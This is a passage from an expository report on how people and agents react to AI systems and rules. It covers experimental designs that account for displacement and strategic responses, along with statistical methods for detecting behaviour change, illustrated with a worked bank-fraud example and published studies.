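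STOC's *Call for Papers* limits each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantive use. They must also record a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The 2027 total alone can't show whether the rules kept submissions down, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them. To estimate the limit's effect, a researcher could start by counting authors who submitted more than five papers in earlier years, then check whether unusually many now submit exactly five. Conferences without a limit would provide an imperfect comparison. If authors send their sixth paper to one of them, its total rises because of STOC's rule, and the comparison exaggerates how much the rule reduced submissions overall.

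The video requirement is easier to study in one respect, because STOC set separate deadlines for papers (November 2) and videos (November 16) and treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. The number of papers withdrawn between those dates would be an upper limit on how many authors gave up at that stage because of the video. It would not show whether the remaining authors understood their work, because AI can help them prepare a talk. To test their understanding, experts could question a random sample of authors, ideally at conferences with and without the requirement.

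The research repository arXiv has also tightened its rules. Maruccia (2026) reports that authors now face a one-year ban if they submit a paper with clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as a chatbot's leftover comments. After the ban, they must publish in a reputable peer-reviewed venue before they can return. A drop in leftover comments would be poor evidence that the rule works, because authors can game it by deleting the comments without checking anything else. To test whether authors check their papers more carefully, a researcher would need to look for errors that are harder to hide, such as invented references, in random samples of papers from before and after the change.

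STOC requires authors to submit their papers to arXiv first, so a ban from arXiv could also keep a researcher out of STOC unless the conference grants an exception.

Website owners have reacted by restricting AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, made blocking these crawlers the default for new customers. Many sites also list the crawlers they don't want in a public file called robots.txt. Archived copies of these files could show when each site changed its rules, and comparing them with the site's rules for search engines would help separate a reaction to AI from a general tightening. But a crawler can ignore the file, so measuring the effect on AI companies would also require records of which pages their crawlers collected. When one company changes a default, thousands of sites may change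 at once, so the number of sites can greatly overstate the number of separate decisions.

### How fast, how large and how reversible

| Case | Reaction | Speed | Size | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German gas stations | Competitors with software match price cuts at once | About a year before margins rise | Margins up about 38% with two adopters | Not measured |
| Uber | Drivers work more, passengers travel less | Mostly within eight weeks | Gain in hourly earnings falls from about 6% to 1% | High: fare cuts have the opposite effects |
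| Kenya | Union campaign, then a government concession | 11 months from national hiring to permanent jobs | Perhaps half of a gap of 0.16 standard deviations | Low: the jobs became permanent |
| STOC | New submission rules | From one annual meeting to the next | Not estimated | High: the committee can revise the rules each year |

The reactions are measured in different units, so their sizes can't be ranked. Their speeds are easier to compare, and they show that an agent that acts often does not necessarily adapt quickly. Pricing software can change a station's price several times a day, yet margins took about a year to move. In their draft, Assad and colleagues cite simulations in which algorithms take a long time to settle on a strategy. A list of who can react to an AI system should therefore record how long each agent takes to find a better rule.

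A three-month study would have captured most of the adjustment to Uber's fares, but it would have missed the rise in the gas stations' margins and the Kenyan government's concession. In the fraud example, the regulator took a year or more to react. The Kenyan case suggests that a government under pressure from a strike can react a little faster.

Whether a reaction can be reversed matters to anyone who plans to try a rule and withdraw it if it fails. Uber could expect drivers' hours to fall again if it cut a fare it had raised, but Kenya's government would still have had 18,000 new permanent employees after ending the contract program.

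## Designing experiments that include the reaction

Randomization protects against confounding, but it doesn't stop the people under study from moving between groups. Suppose the bank blocks marked payments at a randomly chosen half of its merchants. Fraudsters normally make 50 attempts a week in each half, 40 of them marked, and every attempt succeeds unless the bank blocks it. Once the test starts, 20 of the 50 attempts at the treated merchants, 16 marked and 4 unmarked, move to the untreated ones.

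| Per week | Treated merchants | Untreated merchants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts before the test | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Attempts during the test | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Blocked (80% of attempts at treated merchants) | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Successful | 6 | 70 | 76 |

A standard analysis compares the 6 with the 70 and finds a fall of 1 − 6/70, or 91%. Across all merchants, successful fraud fell by only 24%. If no attempts had moved, the analysis would have compared 10 with 50 and found a fall of 80%. Displacement added 11 points to the estimate by lowering the first number from 10 to 6 and raising the second from 50 to 70.

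If the bank blocked marked payments everywhere, fraudsters would have no untreated merchants to move to. The block would stop 80% of frauds at first and 20% once most fraudsters drop the marker, so neither the 91% nor the 24% predicts its effect. Displacement happens because the bank treats only some merchants, and randomizing larger units can contain it. Fraudsters take time to drop the marker, so a test that ends before they do will miss that change, whatever units are randomized.

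The bias from ignoring other people's adjustments can be far larger than 11 points. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) describes an example from the economist James Heckman and colleagues, in which a government considers a college subsidy of p. Let V(a, c) be the value of enrolling when graduates earn a wage premium a and college costs c. A small trial measures V(a₀, c − p) − V(a₀, c), where a₀ is today's premium. A national subsidy would produce more graduates and lower the premium to a₁, so its effect is V(a₁, c − p) − V(a₀, c). In the setting Heckman and colleagues studied, estimates that ignored the change in wages were wrong by about a factor of ten.

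### Whole markets

If fraudsters seldom leave the region where they work, the bank can block marked payments at every merchant in some regions and at no merchant in the others. Comparing the two sets of regions measures the effect of full coverage, including any reaction within a region during the test. Researchers applied the same idea to search advertising, where the type of auction for one keyword has little influence on how advertisers bid for other keywords. They therefore randomized the auction type across groups of keywords rather than across advertisers, who take part in many auctions.

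The design misses reactions that cross between markets, such as a fraudster who switches to an untreated region. It also misses anyone who responds only to a national policy, as the Kenyan teachers' union did. It also shrinks the sample. Wager and Xu point out that a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries has a sample size of at most 100 if it randomizes by country.

### Alternating the rule

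An experimenter with only one market can switch the rule on and off for everybody, a design known as a switchback experiment. At any moment all merchants are under the same rule, so fraud can't move from treated merchants to untreated ones. It can still move from one week to the next if fraudsters wait for the rule to be switched off.

Slow reactions are a bigger problem. Suppose fraudsters take four weeks to discover a block and drop the marker, and don't restore it afterwards. The bank alternates 12 weeks with the block and 12 weeks without it. In the first blocked period, it stops 80 frauds a week for four weeks and 20 a week for the next eight, an average of 40. In the second, it stops 20 a week throughout. Discarding the first four weeks of every period gives the correct effect of a standing block, which is 20 frauds stopped a week. But if the bank switches every week and discards nothing,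 the result depends on how fraudsters respond to a rule that keeps changing, which is why the weekly coin toss described earlier gave an estimate of 50 instead of 20.

Everything else that changes from one period to the next also affects the comparison. Wager and Xu give the example of a ride-sharing company that changes drivers' pay from day to day. If one day is rainy and the next is sunny, the weather may affect profits more than the change in pay does. Having more drivers doesn't reduce this noise, because the weather affects all of them at once. To detect an effect despite the noise, the company has to make large changes to everyone's pay, and some of those changes will be costly mistakes.

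### Varying the share treated

An experimenter can vary the share of each market that is treated, rather than treating all or none of it. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to evaluate job placement assistance for young, educated job seekers in France. They first randomly assigned each of 235 local labor markets a share of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Then they randomly assigned that share of the eligible job seekers in each market to the program.

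Let Y₁(s) be the average outcome of treated people in a market where a share s is treated, and Y₀(s) that of untreated people. The design can recover three effects:

- own-treatment effect at share s: Y₁(s) − Y₀(s)
- displacement of the untreated: Y₀(s) − Y₀(0)
- global effect: Y₁(1) − Y₀(0)

The markets where nobody gets help make the second comparison possible. In an invented example, 30% of job seekers in those markets find stable work. In markets where half get help, 34% of the helped and 26% of the unhelped find it. Comparing people within these markets gives a gain of 8 points, but the overall rate is still 30%, so the program has only changed who gets the jobs.

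The French results were close to this. After eight months, the job seekers chosen for the program were significantly more likely than the rest to have stable jobs. But Crépon and colleagues found that the gains were temporary and seemed to come partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who did not get help from the program. This displacement was worst where job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers, and where the labor market was weak. They concluded that the program had very little net benefit. An ordinary trial in a single city, stopped at eight months, would probably have supported expanding the program.

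Varying the share of merchants covered also shows whether partial coverage predicts the effect of full coverage. Blocking at half of the merchants stopped 24 frauds a week. Blocking at all of them stops 80 a week before fraudsters adapt, rather than the 48 that doubling would suggest, because fraudsters cannot move to merchants without blocking. Trials at several shares in different regions would show how far the number of frauds stopped departs from a proportional increase with coverage.

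*Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (Arkhangelsky and Rutgers, 2025) describes practical drawbacks of these designs. They can be costly to run, their results can be hard to interpret if markets differ a lot, and they often have few markets to compare. Even with 235 markets, the French experiment had an average of only 47 for each share.

### Randomizing both sides of a market

A platform that deals with both buyers and sellers can look for displacement inside a single market. It independently assigns half of the buyers and half of the sellers to treatment, and applies the new rule only when both parties to a transaction are treated. *Randomization Inference in Two-Sided Market Experiments* (Liu, Shaikh and Toulis, 2026) develops statistical tests for this design.

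In the fraud example, the bank would randomize cards and merchants, and block a marked payment only if a treated card pays a treated merchant. Each of the four combinations normally has 25 frauds a week. Suppose 10 frauds on treated cards move from treated merchants to untreated ones. The block stops 12 of the 15 that remain.

| Successful frauds per week | Untreated merchants | Treated merchants |
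|---|---|---|
| Untreated cards | 25 | 25 |
| Treated cards | 35 | 3 |

The block never applies at untreated merchants, so without displacement, treated and untreated cards should have the same amount of fraud there. The table shows 35 for treated cards and 25 for untreated cards. To test whether chance could explain such a gap, Liu and colleagues keep only the pairs with an untreated seller, reshuffle many times which buyers count as treated, and check how often the reshuffled gap is as large as the real one.

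The method assumes that treating a buyer or seller can affect only their own transactions. A fraudster who switches from a treated card to an untreated one breaks this assumption, because the switch adds fraud to the baseline cells. The design is therefore better at detecting displacement than at measuring all of it.

### Randomizing the decision rule

The designs so far randomize who is subject to a given rule. But many AI systems choose whom to treat based on features that people can change, and the main question is which rule to use. *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic* (Munro, 2022) shows why an ordinary test can't determine this.

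In his example, half of a shop's customers will buy a product with or without a coupon. The shop earns $10 from each of them without a coupon and $5 with one. The other half are reluctant and never buy without a coupon, but 75% of them buy with one, earning the shop $5 per sale. The shop can't see which group a customer is in, but it does see that reluctant customers leave the product in their online cart for a while, whereas the others buy at once.

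If the shop hands out coupons at random, nobody has a reason to change their behavior. A coupon raises average profit by $3.75 among people who leave the product in the cart and lowers it by $5 among the rest, so the obvious rule is to give coupons only to people who leave it. If customers didn't react, that rule would earn an average of 0.5 × 3.75 + 0.5 × 10 = $6.88 per customer. But customers can now get a $5 discount by leaving the product in the cart and waiting. Among those who would have bought anyway, the cost of waiting varies evenly between $0 and $10, so half of them wait, and the shop earns an average of $5.63 per customer.

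Let d be the probability that someone who leaves the product in the cart gets a coupon. A lower d makes waiting less attractive, and the average profit is

5 + 1.875d − 1.25d²

This is highest at d = 0.75, where it is $5.70. Repeating the ordinary test after customers have adapted would not find this improvement, because the test holds fixed who waits, and a lower d helps by reducing how many people wait. With d = 1, the test would show that a coupon still raises profit by an average of 83 cents among the people who wait, which would seem to support continuing to give all of them a coupon.

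The experiment that Munro proposes therefore varies the rule:

1. Choose a rule, meaning a probability of treatment for each value of the feature.
2. Apply it to a new group of people, let them respond to it, and record the average outcome.
3. Update a statistical estimate of how the outcome depends on the rule, along with its uncertainty at each possible rule.
4. Choose the next rule by favoring those with a high estimated outcome or high uncertainty, and repeat.

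The procedure needs no model of why or how much people react. Its main assumption is that similar rules produce similar outcomes. In a simulation with 2,000 people in each period, it soon found a rule close to the best one.

Munro based that simulation on a small experiment with two groups of 316 online workers. They answered a question about how much they liked math and an optional algebra problem. Workers in the second group earned a $1 bonus if they solved the problem correctly. Among people who didn't like math, 29% of the first group and 48% of the second answered correctly. The change in behavior was real, but Munro assumed values for the benefits of treating each type of person, so the experiment illustrates the method and doesn't measure the value of a real policy.

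The bank could use the procedure to find the best probability of blocking, which was two-thirds in an earlier example. But Munro's model assumes that people respond only to the current rule, without considering how their behavior will affect later rules. An experiment in Kenya instead randomized the incentives in a scoring rule to fit a model of how people manipulate the rule.

### Small changes around an equilibrium

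Trying out whole rules means exposing everyone to some bad ones. Wager and Xu avoid this by giving every participant a slightly different version of the current rule. Their main example is a platform that pays freelancers p for each job. The platform adds a small amount to the pay of a random half and subtracts the same amount from the pay of the other half. The average stays at p, so the number of people working and the number of jobs each can expect barely change.

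The platform then measures how much a person's own pay affects their decision to work. Call this sensitivity Δ. It overstates the effect of raising pay for everybody, because a general rise would attract more workers and leave each with fewer jobs. If μ is the share of freelancers who are working, the effect on μ of raising everyone's pay by one unit is

Δ / (1 + (pΔ/μ) × ε)

where ε is the percentage rise in each worker's jobs when demand per worker rises by 1%.

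Suppose pay is $20, half of the freelancers are working, and paying one freelancer an extra dollar makes that person 2 percentage points more likely to work. Then pΔ/μ = 20 × 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.8. If there are too many workers for the available jobs, ε is close to 1, and paying everyone a dollar more increases the share working by 0.02/1.8, or about 1.1 points. If everyone is already busy, ε is close to 0 and the increase is about 2 points.

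This design has far more statistical power than randomizing countries or days because every freelancer contributes an observation and both halves experience the same weather. The platform can use the result to adjust p slightly, then measure again. In a simulation that started at a payment of 30, repeating this quickly brought the payment to about 17, close to the best level.

The method requires interference to operate through a known channel, here the total number of people working. The platform must also know how its matching system divides jobs among them. Wager and Xu consider this reasonable, since a company is likely to understand its own system better than it understands its drivers. The bank would have more trouble meeting these requirements. It could vary its threshold slightly from one merchant to the next, but to correct the result it would have to know how criminals divide their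 attempts among merchants, which its own software doesn't control. The method also measures only the slope at the current rule, so it can't predict the effect of a large change.

### Rerunning a designed market

Some markets follow a written procedure, such as an auction or an algorithm that assigns pupils to schools. An analyst who knows the procedure can rerun it with different inputs.

Suppose 100 families could apply to a school with 50 places, which it fills by lottery. An experiment gives half of the families information about the school's quality, and 80% of the informed families apply, compared with 40% of the others. That makes 60 applicants, each with a 5/6 chance of a place. Two-thirds of the informed families and one-third of the others get in, so the information seems to raise a family's chance by 33 percentage points. But if all 100 families had been informed, 80 would have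 applied and 50 would have got in. If none had been informed, 40 would have applied and all of them would have got in, so informing everyone raises a family's chance by 10 points.

*Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* (Munro, 2026) turns this reasoning into an estimator. The estimator reweights the treated participants' bids or school rankings to represent everyone's, then reruns the auction or school assignment to find the prices or admission cutoffs that would result if everyone were treated. It does the same with the untreated participants and compares the outcomes. The method needs data from only one market and doesn't require a particular model of how people choose.

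He applied it to Chile, where an algorithm assigns children to public schools, to study the effect of information about school quality. An estimate that ignored competition for places put the gain in low-income families' access to good schools at nearly 1.5 percentage points. Allowing for competition reduced the estimate to 0.5 points. Giving the information only to selected families raised access by 1.8 points, more than three times as much as giving it to everyone. Families reported whether they had received the information, so these results depend on the statistical adjustment for differences between those who had and those who hadn't.

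The estimator includes the market's reaction but leaves out several reactions by families and schools. It assumes that one family's information doesn't change another family's ranking, which fails if parents talk to each other. The best theoretical results are for procedures in which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. Rerunning the algorithm with the same number of places can't show whether popular schools would expand.

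If the outcome is something like later earnings, the rerun is also missing data, because nobody has observed how pupils would do at schools they did not attend. Arkhangelsky and Rutgers show that the effect of a small policy change can still be estimated. Their method subtracts from each participant's gain the loss to whoever they displace. If a pupil gains $5,000 a year from a place that would have been worth $4,000 to the next applicant in line, the net gain is $1,000. Existing studies of pupils who narrowly got in or narrowly missed out can supply the $4,000 figure. The method works only for small changes, and it too leaves out strategic reporting and the influence of pupils on one another.

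### Subjects who mislead the experimenter

People may react to the experiment itself, as well as to the rule they face, if they know that its results will determine how they are treated later. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) analyze this problem for online advertising auctions in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*. Many of these auctions have only one bidder, so the price depends on the minimum the seller sets. The seller wants to learn the best minimum from the buyer's past decisions, and the buyer knows this.

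For example, a buyer might value each advertisement at $10. The seller offers a price of $8 for 10 rounds and $4 for another 10, then spends the remaining 80 rounds charging whichever price earned more.

| | Honest buyer | Buyer who refuses $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain in the test | $80 | $60 |
| Price afterwards | $8 | $4 |
| Buyer's gain afterwards | $160 | $480 |
| Seller's total revenue | $760 | $360 |

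The buyer gives up $20 during the test to gain $320 later. The seller's data would show no sign of a mistake, because this buyer refused $8 every time and $4 therefore looks like the better price in hindsight. The usual measure of a learning algorithm's success compares its revenue with that of the best fixed price in hindsight, and Amin and colleagues argue that it is useless here for the same reason. They propose *strategic regret*, the revenue lost relative to charging the best price to an honest buyer.

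Whether a seller can avoid that loss depends on the buyer's patience. If the buyer values each round at only 80% of the one before, refusing a price of $8 in each of the first 10 rounds costs the buyer the equivalent of $8.93 today and gains them only $0.23. Amin and colleagues think such impatience is realistic in advertising, since an ad for a new film is almost worthless long after the release. If the buyer is perfectly patient, every pricing algorithm can lose revenue in proportion to the number of rounds, so a longer experiment doesn't solve the problem.

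A seller can make lying more expensive by lengthening the test relative to the period in which it uses the results. With 40 rounds at each price and 20 afterwards, even a patient buyer who refused $8 would lose $80 during the test and gain only $80 afterwards. Amin and colleagues' algorithm works in phases that double in length, and each phase starts with a test and then uses the winning price. Buyers have no reason to lie in the second part of a phase, because their decisions in it never affect later prices.

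Another solution is to set each buyer's price using only other buyers' decisions. Nobody can then lower their own price by refusing an offer, although a group of buyers could still cooperate to lower their prices. Small participants are less of a worry than large ones for a similar reason, since each gains little by misleading the bank. The fraudsters as a group might prefer that the bank adopt the block, which is easier for them to evade than the one-day delay, and they could encourage this by keeping the marker during a test. But each fraudster would lose his own blocked payments and share the benefit with all the others. A large merchant or a rival payment firm has more to gain from misleading the bank and can do it alone.

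Whoever sets the rules can also manipulate the participants. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) looks for learning algorithms that bidders can use safely when the auctioneer can change the auction to exploit them.

### Duration, disclosure and scale

An experiment that includes the reaction usually needs to run longer, tell people more and cover larger units, and each change reduces its power. If an experimenter splits n independent observations equally between two rules, the standard error of the difference is 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one observation. The experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level if the effect is about 2.8 times this standard error.

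Suppose the weekly number of successful frauds has a standard deviation of 15, for reasons unrelated to the block, and the bank can run a switchback experiment for a year.

| Design | Independent observations | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Switch every week | 52 | 12 frauds a week |
| Switch every 13 weeks, discard the first four of each period | 36 | 14 |
| The same, if outside influences last for a whole period | 4 | 42 |

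The first design is the most precise, but it doesn't measure the effect of a standing block, which is 20. The second can detect that effect if influences such as a holiday or a data breach last only a week. If they last for months, each 13-week period is effectively one observation, and the experiment would probably miss the effect. With only four observations, the formula also overstates how well the experiment can detect it. The reaction increases the number of observations needed because it shrinks the effect. Detecting an effect of 20 takes 16 times as many observations as detecting an effect of 80, since the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

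Announcing a rule reduces the experiment's statistical power because news spreads. The bank can vary an unannounced rule from one merchant to the next, but once it publishes a rule, every fraudster may hear of it. It then has to randomize across groups that don't share information, and there may be few of those. To learn how much publication matters, the bank would need four groups, one for each combination of block or no block and announcement or no announcement. The difference between the block's effects when public and when secret has a standard error twice as large as that of the block's average effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many units. The bank should also announce how long the rule will last. Fraudsters who expect a block to end in three months may wait it out, much as firms in Lucas's example invested earlier to get a temporary tax credit.

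The choice of scale has the harshest trade-off, because using larger areas leaves fewer of them to compare. Suppose the change in fraud varies between areas with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. An experiment with 200 cities can detect a fall of about 12 points, enough to find the 20% reduction. With 20 regions and the same variation, the smallest fall it can detect is about 38 points. Regions would probably vary less than cities do, so the loss of power would be somewhat smaller than this.

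If a reaction depends on the scale of the whole program, as a regulator's might, there is only one unit. *Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium* (Menzel, 2025) shows that a single experiment can't identify the effects of some features of a treatment assignment, such as the total share of merchants under the block, because they are the same for everyone in it. If the regulator introduces a new rule because of that share, the rule may affect every merchant in the country, including those in the control group. Comparing the groups would cancel out this effect, however many merchants take part. The bank could learn about the effect only by changing the share for the whole country, or by studying other countries where banks had already done so.

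## Detecting that behaviour has changed

An experiment measures only the reactions that happen while it runs. Fraudsters can change their methods at any time after the launch, so the bank has to keep watching for a *regime change*, a lasting change in the rules the other agents follow. It is hard to distinguish a regime change from ordinary variation without waiting too long. The bank can detect the change without knowing its cause, and finding out whether the AI system caused it requires a separate test.

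### What to record

The bank should record most of what it needs when it makes each decision, because it may not be able to reconstruct the details later.

| Record | Fraud example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Features, with the raw data behind them | Marker, amount, recipient, original payment message | Shows whether payments changed or only the software that reads them |
| Action taken | Blocked, delayed or let through | Shows which outcomes the bank could not observe |
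| Rule in force | Software version, threshold, chance of a random exception | Separates the bank's own changes from other people's |
| Outcome and the date it became known | Customer reports the fraud 23 days later | Allows a fair comparison of recent and older weeks |
| Cases without the AI system | The months before launch, or a random 5% of marked payments exempt from the block | Provides a baseline |

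The raw data matter because a fault in the bank's software can look like a change in behaviour. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If people listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them leave. If a fault stops the software from matching some users to their listening records, recorded activity also falls, but nobody's risk of leaving has changed. Leest and colleagues simulated both cases and estimated the model's accuracy with a standard method that assumes people's behaviour has changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average after a real change in behaviour and by 0.16 after the fault. Likewise, if an update broke the code that reads the marker, the bank's count of marked frauds would fall even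 if fraudsters had changed nothing. Rereading a sample of the original messages would reveal the mistake.

### A cumulative-sum test

Suppose that before the launch an average of 80 of every 100 frauds carried the marker, with a week-to-week standard deviation of 4. Suppose also, for now, that the bank quickly learns which payments were fraudulent, including the ones it blocked. In the first six weeks after the launch, it counts 80, 79, 76, 72, 68 and 62 marked payments per 100 frauds.

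A simple rule would raise an alarm in any week more than three standard deviations below average, which here means below 68. But that rule ignores earlier weeks, so it can miss a small fall that lasts. The cumulative-sum test, introduced by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954, adds up the evidence from successive weeks. If xₜ is the count in week t, the sum is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (80 − xₜ) − 2)

The 2 is an allowance that pulls the sum back toward zero in ordinary weeks. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best allowance is half the size of the change the user most wants to detect, so an allowance of 2 suits a fall from 80 to 76. The bank sets its alarm to sound when the sum exceeds 20, which is five standard deviations.

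| Week | Marked per 100 frauds | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 79 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 76 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 72 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 68 | 10 | 18 |
| 6 | 62 | 16 | 34 |

The alarm sounds in week six. The sum was last at zero in week two, so the usual estimate is that the change began in week three.

The simple rule would also have triggered an alarm in week six, because 62 is the first count below its limit of 68. The cumulative sum detects a smaller fall much sooner. If the count dropped to 76 and stayed there, the simple rule would take 44 weeks on average to detect the change and the cumulative sum about 10, according to a table from the software maker JMP.

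### Delay and false alarms

A lower threshold catches changes sooner but produces more false alarms. Bourazas gives an approximation for the average time between them. With the allowance k and the threshold h both measured in standard deviations, it is

(e^b − b − 1) / 2k², where b = 2k(h + 1.166)

Replacing k with k − δ gives the average delay in detecting a fall of δ standard deviations. The bank's test has k = 0.5 and h = 5. Applied to three possible thresholds, the formula gives these averages, in weeks:

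| Threshold | Between false alarms | To detect a fall to 78 | To detect a fall to 76 | To detect a fall to 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 119 | 17 | 6 | 3 |
| 20 | 938 | 38 | 10 | 4 |
| 28 | 7,020 | 67 | 14 | 5 |

Raising the threshold from 12 to 20 delays detection of a fall to 76 by about four weeks and makes false alarms about eight times rarer. This is usually worthwhile if the bank runs many tests at once, because a threshold of 12 on each of 100 types of payment would produce a false alarm nearly every week. A bank that runs a single test and loses a lot of money with each week of delay might reasonably prefer 12 and accept a false alarm about every two years.

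These figures assume that random variation in one week is independent of random variation in the next. If a data breach or a holiday season affects several weeks in a row, false alarms become more common. In one of Bourazas's examples, a test designed to give a false alarm every 200 periods gives one every 38 when the correlation between neighboring periods is 0.5. The usual remedy is to fit a forecasting model to data from before the launch and apply the test to the model's forecast errors.

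### Break tests and Bayesian detection

The cumulative sum needs a known baseline and tracks one figure at a time. An analyst with several years of records may want to know how many times behavior changed, when, and which relationships changed. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, developed the standard tests for this. For one change in an average, their dating method works as follows:

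1. Pick a possible date and calculate separate averages for the weeks before and after it.
2. Square each week's distance from its own average and add up the squares.
3. Repeat for every possible date and choose the one with the smallest total.

The six weeks of fraud data are far too few for a real test, but they show how the dating works. The total is 241 with no break, and 179, 108, 59, 57 or 100 with a break after week one, two, three, four or five respectively. The method places the break after week four because that gives the lowest total, though week three is nearly as good.

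Splitting the record at some date will reduce the total even if nothing has changed, so a test has to allow for the search for the best date. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, recommend a bootstrap. The analyst fits a model with no break, multiplies each week's error by a random number (+1 or −1, for example), and adds the results to the model's predictions to create an artificial record in which nothing changed. Repeating the search on several hundred such records shows how large a reduction chance alone can produce. If the real reduction is larger than almost all of these, the analyst accepts one break and then tests for a second, continuing in this way up to a limit of, usually, five breaks.

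The same method works for regression coefficients. The bank could test whether the effect of stricter checks on fraud losses changed, while assuming the effect of the holiday season stayed the same. The estimated break date is also useful evidence, and Bai and Perron suggest in their 1995 draft comparing it with the date a policy took effect.

Break tests are poor at detecting recent changes in behaviour. Analysts commonly require every regime to cover at least 15% of the record, so that there is enough data to estimate it. With two years of weekly data, that minimum is 16 weeks, so the test can't place a break in the most recent 15 weeks.

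Bayesian online change-point detection, from Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, works week by week and doesn't require the user to choose the size of the change in advance. It keeps a probability for each possible *run length*, meaning the time since the last change. When a new count arrives, the algorithm

1. calculates how likely that count is for each run length, using only the data since the supposed change
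2. multiplies each run length's probability by that likelihood
3. splits the result between a run that continues and a new one that starts, using an assumed chance of change per period
4. rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

If we assume a 2% chance of a change each week in the fraud data, and that every new marked share is equally likely, the probability that behaviour has changed since the launch is about 1% after week three, 4% after week four, 54% after week five and over 99% after week six. Given the data through week six, the change most likely began in week four (54%), followed by week five (23%) and week three (19%).

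A probability is more useful than an alarm if the bank has several possible responses. At 54% it might pay for extra manual checks, and at 99% it might replace the rule. The method also produces forecasts, which become less certain just after a change because the new run contains little data. But its results depend on the assumed chance of change, and many users would have to guess that figure.

| Method | Suited to | When the change began |
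|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | Weekly monitoring of one figure with a known baseline | Week 3 |
| Break test | A periodic review of a long record | Week 5 |
| Bayesian detection | Weekly monitoring when the size of the change is unknown | Probably week 4 |

The three dates differ because the marked share fell gradually. The break test and the Bayesian method both assume that behaviour changes abruptly and then stays constant, so each gives a single date for a gradual decline.

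### When another agent changes strategy

An AI system that can see another agent's individual actions can detect a change in behaviour without waiting for weekly totals. Researchers in multi-agent learning call the other agent an opponent, even when it is a partner. They usually have the system learn a model of how the opponent acts, compare the model's predictions with the opponent's actions, and change its own policy when the two no longer match.

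Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, keep a running error for a model of each strategy the opponent might be using. After each action, they add 1 − p to a model's error, where p is the probability the model gave that action, and subtract slightly more than the error expected if the model were right. They never let the total fall below zero, much as in a cumulative-sum test. When the current model's error reaches a threshold, the system switches to the model with the lowest error and uses the response it has already learned for that strategy.

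Suppose a model of fraudsters predicts the marker on 80% of frauds, and the bank keeps a running total of the model's errors. A marked fraud adds 0.2 to the total and an unmarked one adds 0.8, for an average of 0.32. If the bank subtracts 0.41 after each fraud, without letting the total fall below zero, the total stays near zero. If only 20% of frauds carry the marker, each adds 0.68 on average, so the total rises by about 0.27 per fraud and would pass a threshold of 5 after about 19 frauds.

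Mridul and colleagues tested the method in a simulated hunt on a 10-by-10 grid. Two predators had to catch two prey, and one predator switched targets every 100 steps. The other saw its partner's moves but not which prey it was chasing. Over 25 runs of 1,000 episodes, the second predator earned an average reward of 89.97 per episode with detection, compared with 60.14 for a predator that had trained with a switching partner but did not try to infer the partner's strategy. Detection also reduced the standard deviation of the rewards from 53.0 to 18.8.

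The test was favorable because the partner had only two strategies, and the system had a model of each and a trained response to each before the hunt began. Mridul and colleagues also did not compare their method with other ways of detecting a switch. A fraudster who invents a new disguise would match none of the stored models. The bank might detect that the old model had failed, but switching to the least bad alternative could leave it with a poor response.

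*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes one algorithm that discards its model when the opponent switches strategy and starts from scratch with random exploration, and another that stores old models in case the opponent returns to an earlier strategy. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes agents that combine the two approaches by reusing a stored policy when they recognise the opponent's behaviour, and otherwise learning a new policy and storing it.

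A third option is to adjust the existing policy. Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026), in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, calculate how the best policy shifts when an opponent's behaviour changes slightly. In a simulated pursuit game, the adjusted policy did better than the old one before any retraining. The method needs a detector to supply what changed and by how much.

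Language models can also infer another player's traits from its past actions. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to rate its partner on traits such as trustworthiness and reliability after every round of a 50-round game. In a cooperative game with partners who sometimes acted out of character, the ratings raised the model's score for identifying who was cooperative from 0.34 to 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the partners' traits never changed in these games. They also instructed the model to focus on dominant patterns rather than isolated events, which could delay the detection of a real switch. If a partner changed after round 25, the old behaviour would make up most of the record until the final round.

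The AI system can also take time to adjust. In an experiment reported in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), an opponent stopped cooperating partway through a game. The language model's cooperation rate immediately dropped by around 20%, then recovered slowly. A measurement taken just after the switch would have overstated the lasting effect.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

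The cumulative-sum example assumed that the bank quickly learns which payments were fraudulent. In practice, it may find out only from an investigation, a customer's complaint or a later chargeback. Suppose customers report half of all frauds within a week and the rest over the next six weeks. The latest week will then show about 40 marked frauds instead of 80, and a test on the raw count will raise a false alarm immediately. Waiting for complete data avoids this but delays the real alarm from week six to week twelve.

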